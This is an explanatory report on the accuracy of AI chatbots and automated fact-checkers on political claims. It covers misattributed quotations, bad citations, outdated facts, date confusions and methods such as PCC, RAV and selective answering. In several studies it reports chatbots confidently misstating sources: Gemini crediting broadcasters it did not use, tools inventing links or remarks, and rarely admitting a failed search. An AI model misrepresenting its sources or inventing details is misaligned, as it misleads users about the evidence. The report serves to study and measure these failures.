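|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 13% | 29% | 58% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16% | 49% | 34% |

When GPT-5.1 named someone, it was wrong about 69% of the time. Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, gave the right name slightly more often but the wrong one far more often. Some of the wrong names may not be real misattributions, because the software that sorted the answers counted any name that looked like an author's. It could have marked a model wrong for mentioning a historical figure as background.

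Nearly every model was best at attributing quotations from white men. With the direct prompt, GPT-5.1 and Claude identified white men about ten percentage points more often than any other group. With the indirect prompt, GPT-5.1 left out the author for 47% of quotations from white men and 64% of those from Black women. Berman and colleagues call such omissions suppression, but they don't claim that naming the author is always correct.

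Matching authors by fame makes the group differences more convincing but doesn't fully explain them. Google results measure how often a name appears online, but a model needs training data that pairs the name with the particular quotation, and a famous person may rarely be quoted. If websites copy quotations from white men more often than quotations from equally famous Black women, the models could have learned the gap from the web. The harm to the authors would be the same, but the remedy might differ.

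The models made far fewer errors when the prompt contained the answer. The researchers added five quotations with their authors to the indirect prompt, including the one in question. GPT-5.1 then failed to name the right author only about 4% of the time, while Llama 4 Maverick, an older open model, still failed about 21%. This was an easy case because the prompt always included the exact quotation and its author. Real search results may contain only part of a quotation, or credit it to two different people.

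These figures come from a general collection of quotations, so they aren't error rates for political ones. A chatbot should do better with a remark that newspapers reported last week, especially if it can search. But the figures do suggest that nobody should trust a model to name the speaker of an obscure quotation from memory.

### How accurate are chatbots' citations?

The EBU study gives the broadest figures on sourcing. Journalists recorded a significant sourcing problem if, for example, an answer cited pages that didn't support it, gave no sources, or made unverifiable claims about its sources.

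| Assistant | Significant sourcing problem | Significant problem of any kind |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 76% |
| ChatGPT | 24% | 36% |
| Copilot | 15% | 37% |
| Perplexity | 15% | 30% |
| All four | 31% | 45% |

Without Gemini, the overall rate of sourcing problems would be about 18%. In 42% of its answers, Gemini gave no link to a specific page. In 54%, it credited a broadcaster by name, with phrases such as "according to", but either gave no link or linked to somebody else. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of answers.

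The wording of the questions probably contributed. Each broadcaster told the assistants to use its own material where possible, and the EBU suggests that Gemini may have claimed to do so without actually doing it. Users who don't name a publication might see fewer such claims. However, the other assistants received the same instruction and mostly avoided the problem, so the wording can't be the whole explanation.

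The journalists were also judging how AI products used their own employers' work, and they knew which product each answer came from. The share of answers with significant sourcing problems ranged from 14% at one broadcaster to 51% at another. Differences in language and in the number of available pages may explain some of that range, but some journalists were probably stricter than others.

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, which allows a rough comparison. Among answers graded by the BBC, Copilot's rate of significant sourcing problems fell from 27% to 10%, while Gemini's stayed at about 47%. The BBC used paid versions of some assistants in the first test and free versions in the second, so the improvement may be slightly larger than it looks.

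*AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, March 2025) reports a harder test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism. Researchers took an excerpt from each of ten articles from each of 20 publishers and asked eight AI search tools for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts that returned the original article in Google's first three results. Across 1,600 queries, the tools gave wrong answers more than 60% of the time. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and Grok 3 had the highest, at 94%.

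The tools rarely indicated that they couldn't find an article. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 excerpts but hedged in only 15 answers and never declined to answer. DeepSeek credited 115 of 200 excerpts to the wrong source. Grok 3 gave 200 citations, and 154 of them led to error pages. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok found more of the right articles than the free ones but also gave more wrong answers, because they declined to answer less often.

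Few people use a chatbot to identify an excerpt, and the researchers tested each excerpt only once per tool. Some publishers also blocked some of the tools from reading their sites, so a blocked tool might have had no way to find the article, but it could still have responded that it couldn't find it. The result is better evidence of how these tools behave when a search fails than of how often their ordinary citations are wrong.

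Some of the errors the Tow Center found matter more to publishers than to readers. For example, Perplexity Pro cited copies of *Texas Tribune* articles on other sites for three of ten excerpts. An exact copy supports a claim as well as the original does, as long as the verifier doesn't count the two as separate sources.

Recent evidence on citations is more limited. In July 2026 the EBU was still quoting its October 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). In the Just Facts test of 2026, which used much newer chatbots, fewer than half of the listed sources both existed and supported the answer. Just Facts decided for itself what counted as valid support and asked unusually precise questions, so its figure isn't comparable with the EBU's. But it gives little reason to think the problem has gone away.

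Most readers won't notice a bad citation. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links.

### When a partisan source is the right one

A correctly credited source may still be a poor one. In the EBU study, ChatGPT and Copilot both cited a Czech website, prvnizpravy.cz, in answers about Zelensky's clothes. Czech military intelligence had identified the site as spreading Russian disinformation. Gemini used two Kremlin pages and one from a Russian embassy to answer a question about how long Vladimir Putin had been president. None of the three pages mentioned that constitutional changes had allowed him to stay in office.

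Whether a partisan or state-run source is suitable depends on the question the verifier is answering. The Kremlin's website is a good source for what Putin said in a speech, often better than a newspaper's summary, but a bad source for whether he was right. Counting how often a chatbot cites such sites therefore doesn't show how often it misleads people. Measuring that requires checking what the chatbot used each site for.

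NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an August 2026 test in which the American public radio network and NewsGuard compared chatbots with search engines. A chatbot failed if, for example, it repeated a false story as true or didn't challenge a question based on one. A search engine failed if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information. Chatbots failed less often, yet they mostly cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites at about the same rate as the search engines linked to them. The chatbots must sometimes have cited a propaganda site without adopting its story, perhaps to show where the story came from.

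This result is fairly encouraging for chatbots, because the standard for search engines was lenient, requiring only one accurate link on the first page. But a person who sees ten links can notice that some come from a state broadcaster, while a chatbot may combine all those sources in one confidently worded paragraph.

Voters also need to reach official sources. States United collected 497 answers to voters' questions from ChatGPT and Google AI in autumn 2025 and another 402 in early 2026. In the second round, it collected some of the Google answers through an account with a history of election-sceptic browsing. The tools were inconsistent about where they sent voters, whichever account was used.

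### Factually and the Chicago pastor

Factually is a website that publishes automated fact-checks in response to users' questions. The blogger aphyr came across two of its articles about a pastor in Chicago. A federal agent had hit the pastor with a pepper ball, a projectile filled with an irritant, during a protest against the immigration agency ICE. One article concluded that the available materials didn't support the claim that ICE agents had shot a pastor in October. The other found no credible reporting that identified such a pastor.

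Both were wrong about the incident. Fox News had reported it on October 8, 2025, under a headline that mentioned the pastor and the pepper ball, and an official at the Department of Homeland Security had posted about it. The Fox headline refers to a "federal agent", so a careful checker might have asked whether the agent worked for ICE. Factually's articles instead reported no sign that anyone had hit a pastor.

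According to aphyr, Factually has a language model turn the user's question into search queries, runs up to three searches, and gives the top nine pages to a pair of models that write the article. For the question about the pastor, the searches found reports on other incidents, including one in which a pepper ball hit a reporter's vehicle. The citations to these reports were real, and as far as aphyr describes the articles, they didn't invent what the pages contained.

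The articles qualified their verdict by referring to "the provided materials". Taken literally, the verdict was that nine web pages didn't mention the incident, which may well have been accurate. But under the heading "Fact check", most people will read it as a verdict on whether the incident happened. As aphyr points out, choosing the sources is part of checking a fact, and Factually had chosen these itself. National news outlets had covered the incident, so finding no mention of it was much better evidence that the search was bad than that the claim was false.

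One of the articles also discussed "who might be promoting a pastor-victim narrative", which cast suspicion on people for repeating something true. Even aphyr, who had read the original reports, briefly doubted them after seeing the articles.

Two articles can't show how often Factually is wrong, and aphyr found them by chance while looking for sources on the subject. The post doesn't include a reply from the site. The post's broader criticism, that a polished article can hide a search of only nine pages, applies to any verifier that doesn't show how it searched.

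### Does the speaker's name change the verdict?

Crediting a claim to the wrong person can also make the verdict wrong. If a governor says, "Our state has added 50,000 jobs," and a verifier credits the remark to another state's governor, it will look up the wrong state's employment figures and may use them to reject a true claim. Those figures can be accurate, and the verdict and citation can look right too.

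A speaker's name could bias a model's verdict even when the claim is correctly attributed. DeVerna and colleagues included the speaker's name in their prompts, which is probably necessary for a fair test of PolitiFact claims. Their accuracy figures therefore include the effect of any tendency the models have to judge speakers by reputation or party, but can't be used to measure that effect.

As with half-truths, a researcher could measure this by giving a verifier the same claims under different names. The truth of the claims must not depend on the speaker, as with a claim about the national unemployment rate on a stated date. The claims would also have to be new, because if the researcher credited a well-known claim of Trump's to Biden, the verifier might answer "false" because Biden never said it. That answer would look like bias against Biden, even though it would be correct about who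 said it.

The researcher would also need to repeat each question with the same name, because verdicts can change even when the name doesn't. Suppose 30 of 200 verdicts change when the speaker changes from a Democrat to a Republican. The speaker's party probably matters little if 24 also change when the verifier answers again with the same name, but it matters a lot if only 3 do. The researcher would also need to check which party each change hurts. If 15 verdicts were harsher on the Democrat and 15 were harsher on the Republican, this would show that names affect the verifier, but not that it favours one side.

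If a model has no other evidence, it is reasonable for the speaker's name to affect its verdict somewhat. The head of a national statistics office is more likely to be right about unemployment than a candidate is. Once the model has the official figures, the speaker's identity should make almost no difference. The most informative version of the experiment would therefore run every claim twice, with and without the evidence, to test whether the name still changes the verdict when the model has the figures.

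## How do dates and changing facts lead to wrong verdicts?

A verifier can attribute a claim to the right speaker and find accurate figures but still give the wrong verdict because it checks the claim against the wrong time. Four dates matter: when the speaker made the claim, what period it describes, when the evidence was published, and when a user asks for the verdict.

### One claim, four dates

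Suppose the premier of an invented country says on March 10, 2025, "Unemployment is at a ten-year low." A user asks a chatbot about this on November 20, 2026. The lowest monthly rate from 2015 to 2024 was 4.0%, and these are some of the later figures:

| Month measured | Unemployment | Published |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 3.8% | March 3, 2025 |
| March 2025 | 4.1% | May 5, 2025 |
| August 2025 | 3.6% | October 6, 2025 |
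| September 2026 | 5.3% | November 2, 2026 |

The premier was right because the newest figure on the day of the speech was 3.8%, but the same sentence would be wrong on November 20, 2026. Confusing any two of the four dates can reverse the verdict.

| Dates confused | What the verifier does | Its wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and request | Assumes the premier spoke this month and finds 5.3% | False |
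| Claim and period | Uses the rate for the month of the speech, 4.1%, which nobody knew until May | False |
| Claim and evidence | Uses a 2026 revision that raised the January figure to 4.1% | False |
| Period and evidence | Finds a report published in March 2025 and takes its figure of 4.4%, the average for 2024, as the current rate | False |
| Period and request | Counts ten years back from November 2026 and finds the lower rate of August 2025 | False |
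| Evidence and request | Checks a candidate who repeats the sentence in November 2026, and treats news reports from March 2025 as current | True |

The revision is the only debatable case. Under PolitiFact's rules, a later revision wouldn't count against the premier, but a user who wants to know what unemployment was in January 2025 needs the revised figure. A chatbot can explain that the claim was true in March 2025 and no longer is, but PolitiFact, FEVER and AVeriTeC have no label for that.

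### Which years should the verifier look at?

Many claims don't specify a time period, and a politician can pick the years that look best. In *TSVer*, Strong and Vlachos (2025) tested whether models choose suitable years. They collected 304 real claims from 41 fact-checking organisations and 400 time series (figures recorded year by year) from Our World in Data, a website that compiles public statistics.

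The model reads the titles and descriptions of the series and picks the relevant ones. It then picks countries and years, and software loads the matching figures. Finally, the model chooses one of AVeriTeC's four labels. For comparison, annotators who had read the fact-checkers' articles marked which series and years mattered.

The score for choosing evidence is the F1 score for picking the right series multiplied by the overlap in years. The overlap is the number of years that both the model and the annotators chose, divided by the number that at least one of them chose.

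For a claim Boris Johnson made in 2021 about British emissions and economic growth, the annotators chose the period 1990 to 2020, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose 1990 to 2019. The overlap is 30 ÷ 31, or 0.97, but the missing year, 2020, was the important one because the original fact-check said that Johnson had relied on old figures that left out the pandemic.

The table shows results on the 280 test claims. The last column follows from the total number of series each model retrieved.

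| Model | Choice of series and years (0 to 100) | Right verdicts | Series retrieved per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.9 | 63.6% | 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.8 | 62.9% | 8 |
| Ministral 8B | 11.0 | 54.3% | 61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2 | 23.2% | 112 |

A verifier that labeled every claim *refuted* would be right about 54% of the time, and the best two models, both from 2025, beat that by only about ten percentage points. Llama did much worse, partly because it retrieved more figures than it could process at once, which made it fail outright on 42.5% of the claims.

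The low scores for choosing evidence don't necessarily mean that the models usually picked the wrong years, since retrieving unnecessary series also lowers the score. If a claim needs three series and the model retrieves those three plus seven others, its F1 is 0.46, so it can't score above 46 even if it gets every year right. The score is also only loosely related to verdict accuracy. Mistral Large scored only 20.0 for its choice of evidence, but 62.1% of its verdicts were right, almost the same share as Gemini's.

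### Facts that changed after training

What a model learned in training can be out of date even for changes that happened before its training data ended. A rule that was in force for ten years appears on far more web pages than the rule that replaced it a month before the data ends, so the model may give the old rule even though its training data included the new one.

During the 2024 British election, a chatbot gave an outdated threshold for declaring donations to parties. It said £7,500, although the threshold had risen to £11,180 in November 2023, according to the Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to questions about the 2024 UK election*.

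Models can still give outdated answers when they search the web. Search Engine World's *AI Invented Zero Changes and Missed 242 Real Ones* describes a test from mid-2026 in which 242 of 1,500 answers (16%) were out of date. In one run, Google's AI Mode correctly gave Germany's standard value-added tax rate as 19%, but said the reduced rate of 7% for restaurants had expired at the end of 2023. The reduced rate did expire then, but it returned on January 1, 2026. A verifier that relied on this answer would reject a German minister's true statement that the 7% rate applies to restaurants.

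This test comes from a search-industry website and covers consumer products as well as laws, so the 16% isn't an error rate for political claims. But the systems missed many real changes and reported no false ones, so an answer that a rule is still the same deserves more suspicion than an answer that it has changed.

An answer that includes a current date can also be outdated. Qwen, a Chinese model, wrote in German that the iPhone 16 was Apple's current series "as of July 2026", ten months after the iPhone 17 came out. It answered correctly in English the same day.

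It's hard to tell how many political errors come from outdated facts, because most studies count them together with other mistakes. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* lists out-of-date information and wrong chronology as separate kinds of error. But Popular Information's *What happens when you trust AI for news* reports the EBU study's headline figure, that 20% of answers had major accuracy problems of any kind, including invented details. The study of voter questions before the 2026 midterms also combined outdated answers with inaccurate ones. Bot Mutiny reports that Claude and Copilot produced three quarters of the clear errors in that study. All seven tools faced the same changing rules, so many of these errors were probably avoidable.

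### Ten weeks of the same questions

The British charity Full Fact looked at outdated answers separately. It put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and published its first results in October 2026. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers 22 questions, whose repeated answers its staff scored by hand. The questions range from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. There were five criteria:

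| Criterion | What a good answer does |
|---|---|
| Factuality | Makes accurate claims and represents the evidence correctly |
| Transparency | Communicates uncertainty, cites good sources and separates fact from opinion |
| Timeliness | Gives current information and recognises when it may be out of date |
| Consistency | Stays materially the same over time and when the user rewords the question |
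| Civic responsibility | Is balanced, doesn't amplify misinformation and helps people take part in democracy |

Timeliness and consistency can conflict. If a benefit rate changes in week five, a chatbot that gives the same figure for all ten weeks is consistent but wrong about half the time. Scorers therefore need to know when each fact changed to judge whether a changed answer is an error.

Full Fact describes the results as mixed. Chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the core misinformation behind some of the most sensitive ones. But they sometimes presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure, which can harm people when the answer concerns their rights or benefits.

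Several chatbots also left out necessary caveats about the UK's four nations and presented a rule from one of them as if it applied across the UK. For example, prescriptions are free in Wales, but many people in England pay for them. The correct verdict on a politician's claim that prescriptions are free therefore depends on which nation the claim is about.

The report's title describes an answer that changes from wrong to right overnight. Full Fact found clear inconsistencies in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer. Even rare changes matter, though, because most users ask once. Someone who asks on Sunday can't know that the answer will be different on Monday, and a researcher who tests the chatbot only on Monday will record no error.

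Small error rates add up over repeated questions. If a chatbot has a 98% chance of answering correctly each day, and the days are independent, the chance that it's right on all 70 days is

0.98⁷⁰ ≈ 0.24.

Google DeepMind tested whether models get easy questions right every time, and the best model scored 92.4% (Rojas, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, December 2026).

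An answer can change from one day to the next because the model picks its words partly at random, its search returns different pages, or the company has updated the product. Researchers could narrow down the cause by asking each question several times a day. If the answers vary as much within a day as between days, randomness alone could explain the changes.

The study's 22 questions, all for a British audience, are too few to estimate how often chatbots are wrong in general. The trade publication Disrupts, which puts the number of models at five, ran the headline *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*, which is considerably harsher than the charity's own summary.

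### Old words and old pictures

Suppose a finance minister says in 2022 that she will not raise fuel duty, then raises it in 2026. The next day, someone posts the 2022 video with the caption "She promised this last week." The video is real and the minister did say those words, so a verifier that checks only who said them may call the post true. To find the error, it also has to check when she said them.

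A new statement can also contain an old number. In 2024 the Reuters Institute asked chatbots about the Labour Party's claim that its plans would save families up to £300 a year on energy bills from 2030. The figure came from a report that didn't assess Labour's plans and compared electricity bills in 2030 with those of July to October 2023. Full Fact had already called the figure out of date, but at least one chatbot still gave a false or misleading answer. A search for "£300" and "energy bills" can easily find pages that repeat the number but leave out the comparison period.

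People who mislead with pictures usually present an old one as showing a new event. Full Fact asked five models about a video of a march by Unite the Kingdom, a right-wing protest movement. The video was from September 2025, but ChatGPT and three Gemini models wrongly said it showed the march of May 2026. The May march did take place, so a search would have found plenty of reports of it, but those reports don't show when the video was filmed.

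Models also make the opposite mistake of attributing new footage to earlier events. Grok claimed that a video the Metropolitan Police had shared of a crowd at a Unite the Kingdom rally was from an anti-lockdown protest in 2020. When Full Fact asked about footage of a fire near Glasgow Central Station, ChatGPT answered that it matched footage an Israeli outlet had first posted on October 26, 2024, and named a street in Tel Aviv. Such exact details make a wrong answer look well researched. Gemini 3.1 Pro instead called real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates AI-generated. Making models more suspicious of pictures would therefore prevent some errors and cause others.

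### Evidence from after the claim

When researchers test verifiers on claims from months or years ago, the web and the models' training data may contain corrections, revised statistics and court rulings that nobody had when the claims were made. Like published fact-checks, this later material can inflate test scores.

Shukla, Dutta and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Recon, Answer, Verify*, tried to measure the effect with a dataset called Politi-Fact-Only. They started with 3,000 claims, split almost evenly between five labels (with Pants on Fire merged into False), and the matching PolitiFact articles. Over about three months, three annotators deleted what the fact-checkers had added after the claim, such as rulings, hints at the ruling and comments connecting facts. They kept facts that existed when the speaker made the claim. They dropped 18 claims that had too little evidence left, leaving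 2,982.

One of the claims is that a photo shows a crash in Eminence, Indiana. A Facebook user had posted the photo during icy weather, but it was a year old and showed a 133-vehicle crash in Fort Worth, Texas. The annotators deleted the comment that "one old picture is being mischaracterized", so the model has to compare the dates and places itself.

Shukla and colleagues report that removing this material lowered macro F1 by an average of 22% across three small models.

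| Model | Macro F1 with the full articles | Macro F1 on Politi-Fact-Only |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.59 | 0.20 |

These scores actually fell by 26 percentage points on average. The 22% matches the average fall in accuracy, so the researchers seem to have mixed up the two measures. Llama and Gemma fell to about 0.20, the score expected from random guessing among five equally common labels. Almost all of their apparent skill with the full articles came from text that the annotators later removed. Scores for the researchers' proposed question-and-answer method fell less.

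The exact size of the fall in scores is uncertain, since small changes to the prompt alone moved some scores by up to ten points. The fall also has more than one cause. A sentence such as "so the claim is incorrect" gives away the answer regardless of when it was written, so removing it tests whether the model can reach a verdict without the journalist's conclusion. Removing a statistic published after the speech would test whether the model can reach a verdict without later information. The annotators removed mostly commentary, so the fall mainly reflects the loss of journalists' conclusions.

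Checking a claim on the day it is made is probably even harder, because the verifier has to find the relevant facts itself. The facts left in Politi-Fact-Only are ones a journalist had already found and considered relevant.

Dates in a dataset can also be wrong. In the researchers' illustration of the Eminence claim, the claim is dated November 2018, more than two years before the photo was taken. The error may be only in the illustration, but a verifier that strictly enforced that date would have to discard the fact that settles the claim, because the Fort Worth crash hadn't happened yet.

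### Before and after a fact-check appears

Full Fact's other investigation, published on August 28, 2026, shows directly how later evidence affects chatbots' answers. From February, its reporters wrote neutral questions about claims they were checking. They put each question to Grok 4, ChatGPT 5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro just before publishing their article, and again afterwards.

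In the first five months, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and 6 after. Many of these entries cover several models that got the same claim wrong, so there were more than 39 wrong answers. Grok was wrong in 23 of the 33 cases before publication. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions the models answered correctly, so these counts can't be turned into error rates.

Five of the six later errors repeated earlier ones. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro still gave the wrong date for the Unite the Kingdom video. The sixth was a new error by Grok, which was asked whether Keir Starmer had banned New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, from the UK. Before the fact-check came out, Grok correctly answered no but invented a remark by Mamdani that the UK had "lost its moral compass". Afterwards, it dropped the remark but claimed that Mamdani wasn't the mayor of New York. He had taken office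 in January 2026, so Grok was probably relying on outdated knowledge from its training.

Most of the mistakes did not recur, and several of the corrected answers cited Full Fact's articles. A chatbot that now debunks a rumour may therefore have endorsed it a week ago, before a journalist had checked it. Full Fact did not compare these claims with ones it had published nothing about, so other news reports or chance may explain some of the improvement.

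OpenAI and Google both objected that Full Fact had used their developer interfaces, which don't necessarily behave like the chatbots most people use. OpenAI added that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the pictures themselves. This is a fair point about the visual claims, because a model that can't open the link has only the wording of the question to go on, although it could have abstained.

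Google also objected that the models were out of date, and said that Gemini's website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company tried them. But Google ran its test after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors. The fact-checks were probably online by then, so the test doesn't show how the website would have answered when the claims were new.

### Why breaking news is hardest

In the first hours after an event, there may be no reliable reports, early reports may be wrong, and old pictures spread before anyone can trace them. Finding nothing in a search is also weaker evidence against a claim then than it is later. Suppose a rumour that a minister has resigned has an even chance of being true. If a search after five minutes would find a true resignation with a probability of only 0.2, finding nothing lowers the chance that the rumour is true to 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or 44%. By the next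 day, the probability of finding a true resignation might be 0.99, and finding nothing would lower the chance that the rumour is true to 1%. If a verifier answers "there is no evidence of this" both times, only the next-day answer gives a good reason to doubt the rumour.

Language models made several documented errors about the 2026 war between Iran and the US and Israel. Grok said a 2022 video of a fire in Saudi Arabia showed Tel Aviv under Iranian missile attack, and it made the same mistake with the Glasgow fire. Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a fake photo of an Iranian children's funeral as real. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Flash did the same with a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant, and Grok still accepted it after Full Fact had debunked it.

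One claim in British politics depended on whether preparations for Number 10 North, a government office, had begun before Andy Burnham, now prime minister, won election as MP for Makerfield. Grok treated a lease notice from Manchester City Council as evidence that they had. The notice concerned a different building, so it could not show when preparations began, even if its date fitted the story. Grok corrected itself after Full Fact published its article.

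The strongest evidence that chatbots can answer questions about recent news accurately comes from Suzgun and colleagues, who gave them multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC reports. The best chatbots did very well, with Gemini 3 Flash scoring 95.6% and Grok 4 scoring 95.0%, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*. Grok did badly in Full Fact's test, and the difference in the questions probably explains much of the gap. Every BBC question was designed to have a reliable published report behind it, while Full Fact asked about doubtful claims before its own report existed. Chatbots seem able to handle recent news once a trustworthy outlet has covered it. Even then, accuracy varies by language, averaging 79.3% on questions from the BBC's Hindi service and 88.9% to 91.3% on questions from the other five services.

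Chatbots used to avoid many of these errors by declining to answer. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* reports NewsGuard's finding that leading chatbots declined 31% of its prompts about false news claims in August 2024 but none in August 2025, by which time they had gained live web search. NewsGuard considers the drop in refusals a key reason they repeated more falsehoods, since some of the pages they now find come from propaganda networks that publish material for chatbots to pick up.

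## What reduces these errors?

Most remedies reduce one kind of error but have a drawback. Giving a model fact-checkers' summaries makes it far more accurate, but only on claims that journalists have already checked. Training a model with and without the evidence makes it depend on what it cites, but it may then abstain too often. TRACER finds more half-truths but raises more false alarms. Other remedies change when a model searches, how it divides up a claim, which claims it rules on and how much work people do.

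### Searching only when the model is unsure

Searching for evidence on every claim costs money, and bad results can lead a model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. A model that never searches has only what it retained from training. Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency (PCC), a method Wang and colleagues published in January 2026, uses two scores from 0 to 1 to determine whether and how the model searches for each claim.

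Certainty is the difference between the model's probabilities for "true" and "false", or 1 if the two most likely words mean the same verdict. Consistency is 1 minus the average probability that explanations assuming the claim is true contradict those assuming it is false.

Two cut-offs, one for each score, sort the claims into four groups.

| Certainty | Consistency | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
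| High | High | Answers at once from memory |
| High | Low | Searches with a query based on the explanations that contradict each other most |
| Low | High | Asks the model what information is missing, then searches for that |
| Low | Low | Searches deeply, with repeated queries and checks on whether the evidence is sufficient |

The researchers combine the two scores into a single confidence figure by taking their harmonic mean, 2 × certainty × consistency ÷ (certainty + consistency), so high certainty can't make up for unstable explanations. For example, a certainty of 0.9 and a consistency of 0.2 give 0.33, while an ordinary average would give 0.55.

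The table compares PCC with FIRE, which uses the model's stated confidence to determine when to search. Both used GPT-4o, and the figures are F1 scores.

| Claims | FIRE, true claims | PCC, true claims | FIRE, false claims | PCC, false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Written by language models | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Several steps, from Wikipedia | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.76 |

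The reported 15.2% improvement on false claims is a rise from one earlier system's score of 0.66 to 0.76. The best earlier system, SAFE, scored 0.68 on those claims, so the gain over it is 0.08. Two of the three test sets had fewer than 200 claims, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

PCC helped weak models most. On the claims written by language models, it raised GPT-3.5's F1 on false claims from 0.23 to 0.66, but GPT-4.1's only from 0.65 to 0.68. The benefit may also be small for today's models.

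The combined confidence figure was better calibrated than stated confidence in all 15 pairings of model and test set. But consistency alone did better than the combination in nine of them, which suggests that the explanations provide most of the useful information. They also require the most computation. With three on each side, the system must write six explanations and compare nine pairs in both directions before it searches for anything.

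It isn't clear that each group gets the right kind of search. When certainty was high and consistency low, the targeted search did better than the deep one on all three test sets. When certainty was low and consistency high, the paper's text contradicts its table of results about which search did better on two of the three.

None of the test sets was about politics, where the first row of the routing table is the riskiest. A model that learned last year's unemployment rate may be certain of it and repeat it in every explanation. PCC would then answer without searching and misjudge a claim about the current rate. A verifier for political claims should probably search whenever the answer could have changed, however confident the model is.

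### Recon, Answer, Verify

A model that reads a claim and a long article together may overlook part of the claim or follow the article's general tone. The method that Shukla and colleagues call Recon, Answer, Verify (RAV) splits the work between three copies of a model:

1. A question generator reads the claim, but not the evidence. It notes what still needs checking and asks one question. For the claim that a photo shows a crash in Eminence, Indiana, it might ask, "Where was the photo taken?"
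2. An answer generator reads the question and the evidence, and replies, "Fort Worth, Texas."
3. The question generator reads the answer and either asks another question or stops. It can ask up to ten.
4. A label generator reads the claim, the questions and the answers, writes out its reasoning and picks a label. It doesn't see the evidence either.

Some questions are about whether a complete statement is true, and others are about a missing name, place or date. The generator receives each answer before it produces the next question, so it can follow up on earlier answers.

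On RAWFC, a set of fact-checked claims with three labels, RAV reached a macro F1 of 0.675, compared with 0.539 for HiSS. That is a gain of about 14 points, which the researchers report as a relative gain of 25.28%. On Wikipedia claims that take two to four steps to check, RAV beat an earlier system by one to three points. The earlier systems ran on a GPT-3.5 model, so newer models may account for some of the improvement.

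RAV helped much less with political claims. On LIAR-RAW, a set of political claims with finer labels, its best score was 0.293, below HiSS's 0.375. The next table shows macro F1 on Politi-Fact-Only, the dataset without the journalists' conclusions, where random guessing would score about 0.20.

| Model | Direct prompt | RAV |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.21 | 0.27 |
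| Gemma 2 9B | 0.20 | 0.16 |

The comparison isn't exact, because RAV used versions of these models with extra training in following instructions. That should have favoured RAV, yet only Llama improved by more than a point. With the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, RAV reached 0.38, which is still too low to rely on.

The researchers also tried writing all the questions at once and taking the majority verdict from three runs. With Llama 3.1 70B, this scored higher than asking the questions one at a time, by about 12 points on RAWFC and 11 on LIAR-RAW, but it did worse on the Wikipedia claims. For real-world claims, repeating the process may matter more than asking the questions in sequence.

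RAV also needs many more model calls than a direct prompt, about 14 instead of one for the hardest Wikipedia claims, which took six questions on average. The tests supplied the evidence, so they don't show how well RAV would do if it had to search for it. The answer generator struggled when the supplied evidence was insufficient. RAV can also miss half-truths, because the label generator can't consider an omitted fact unless one of the questions brings it out.

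### Ruling on fewer claims

A verifier can also reduce its errors by ruling only on the claims where it is most confident. Suppose it gets 70 of 100 claims right when it rules on all of them. If it rules only on the 60 where it is most confident and gets 51 right, its accuracy rises from 70% to 85%.

| Claims | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 70 | 30 | 30% |
| The 60 most confident | 51 | 9 | 15% |
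| The other 40 | 19 | 21 | 53% |

Letting the verifier leave 40 of 100 claims unanswered halves the error rate among its rulings, from 30% to 15%, but it would have been right on 19 of those 40. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong verdict does. If a right verdict earns 1 point and a wrong one loses w points, answering everything scores 70 − 30w and answering selectively scores 51 − 9w. Selective answering is better when w is above about 0.9, which includes any case where a wrong verdict does at least as much harm as a right one does good.

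The method works only if right verdicts tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the 60 chosen claims would contain about 42 right verdicts and 18 wrong ones, and the error rate would still be 30%. If the model were most confident about its mistakes, the error rate would rise. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) states formally that if confidence ranks answers correctly, the error rate is guaranteed to fall as the system answers fewer questions.

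Good ranking is different from good calibration. A model that gives 99% confidence to every right verdict and 98% to every wrong one is badly overconfident, but it ranks its verdicts perfectly, and discarding those below 99% would remove every error. A model whose confidence always equals its overall accuracy is well calibrated but doesn't rank its verdicts at all.

A model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better on some kinds of questions than on others. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) describes tests in which small models checked their own answers. The researchers ranked Qwen 7B's answers by confidence and measured the error rate among the top 80%. On science questions, the error rate was 37% when they ranked answers by average word probability and 27% when they used the self-check. On questions designed to attract common misconceptions, the self-check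 reduced the error rate only from 44% to 40%, while ranking by total probability reduced it to 38%. The paper warns that a self-check can do harm if it gives wrong answers higher confidence. Political rumours are probably more like the misconception questions than the science questions.

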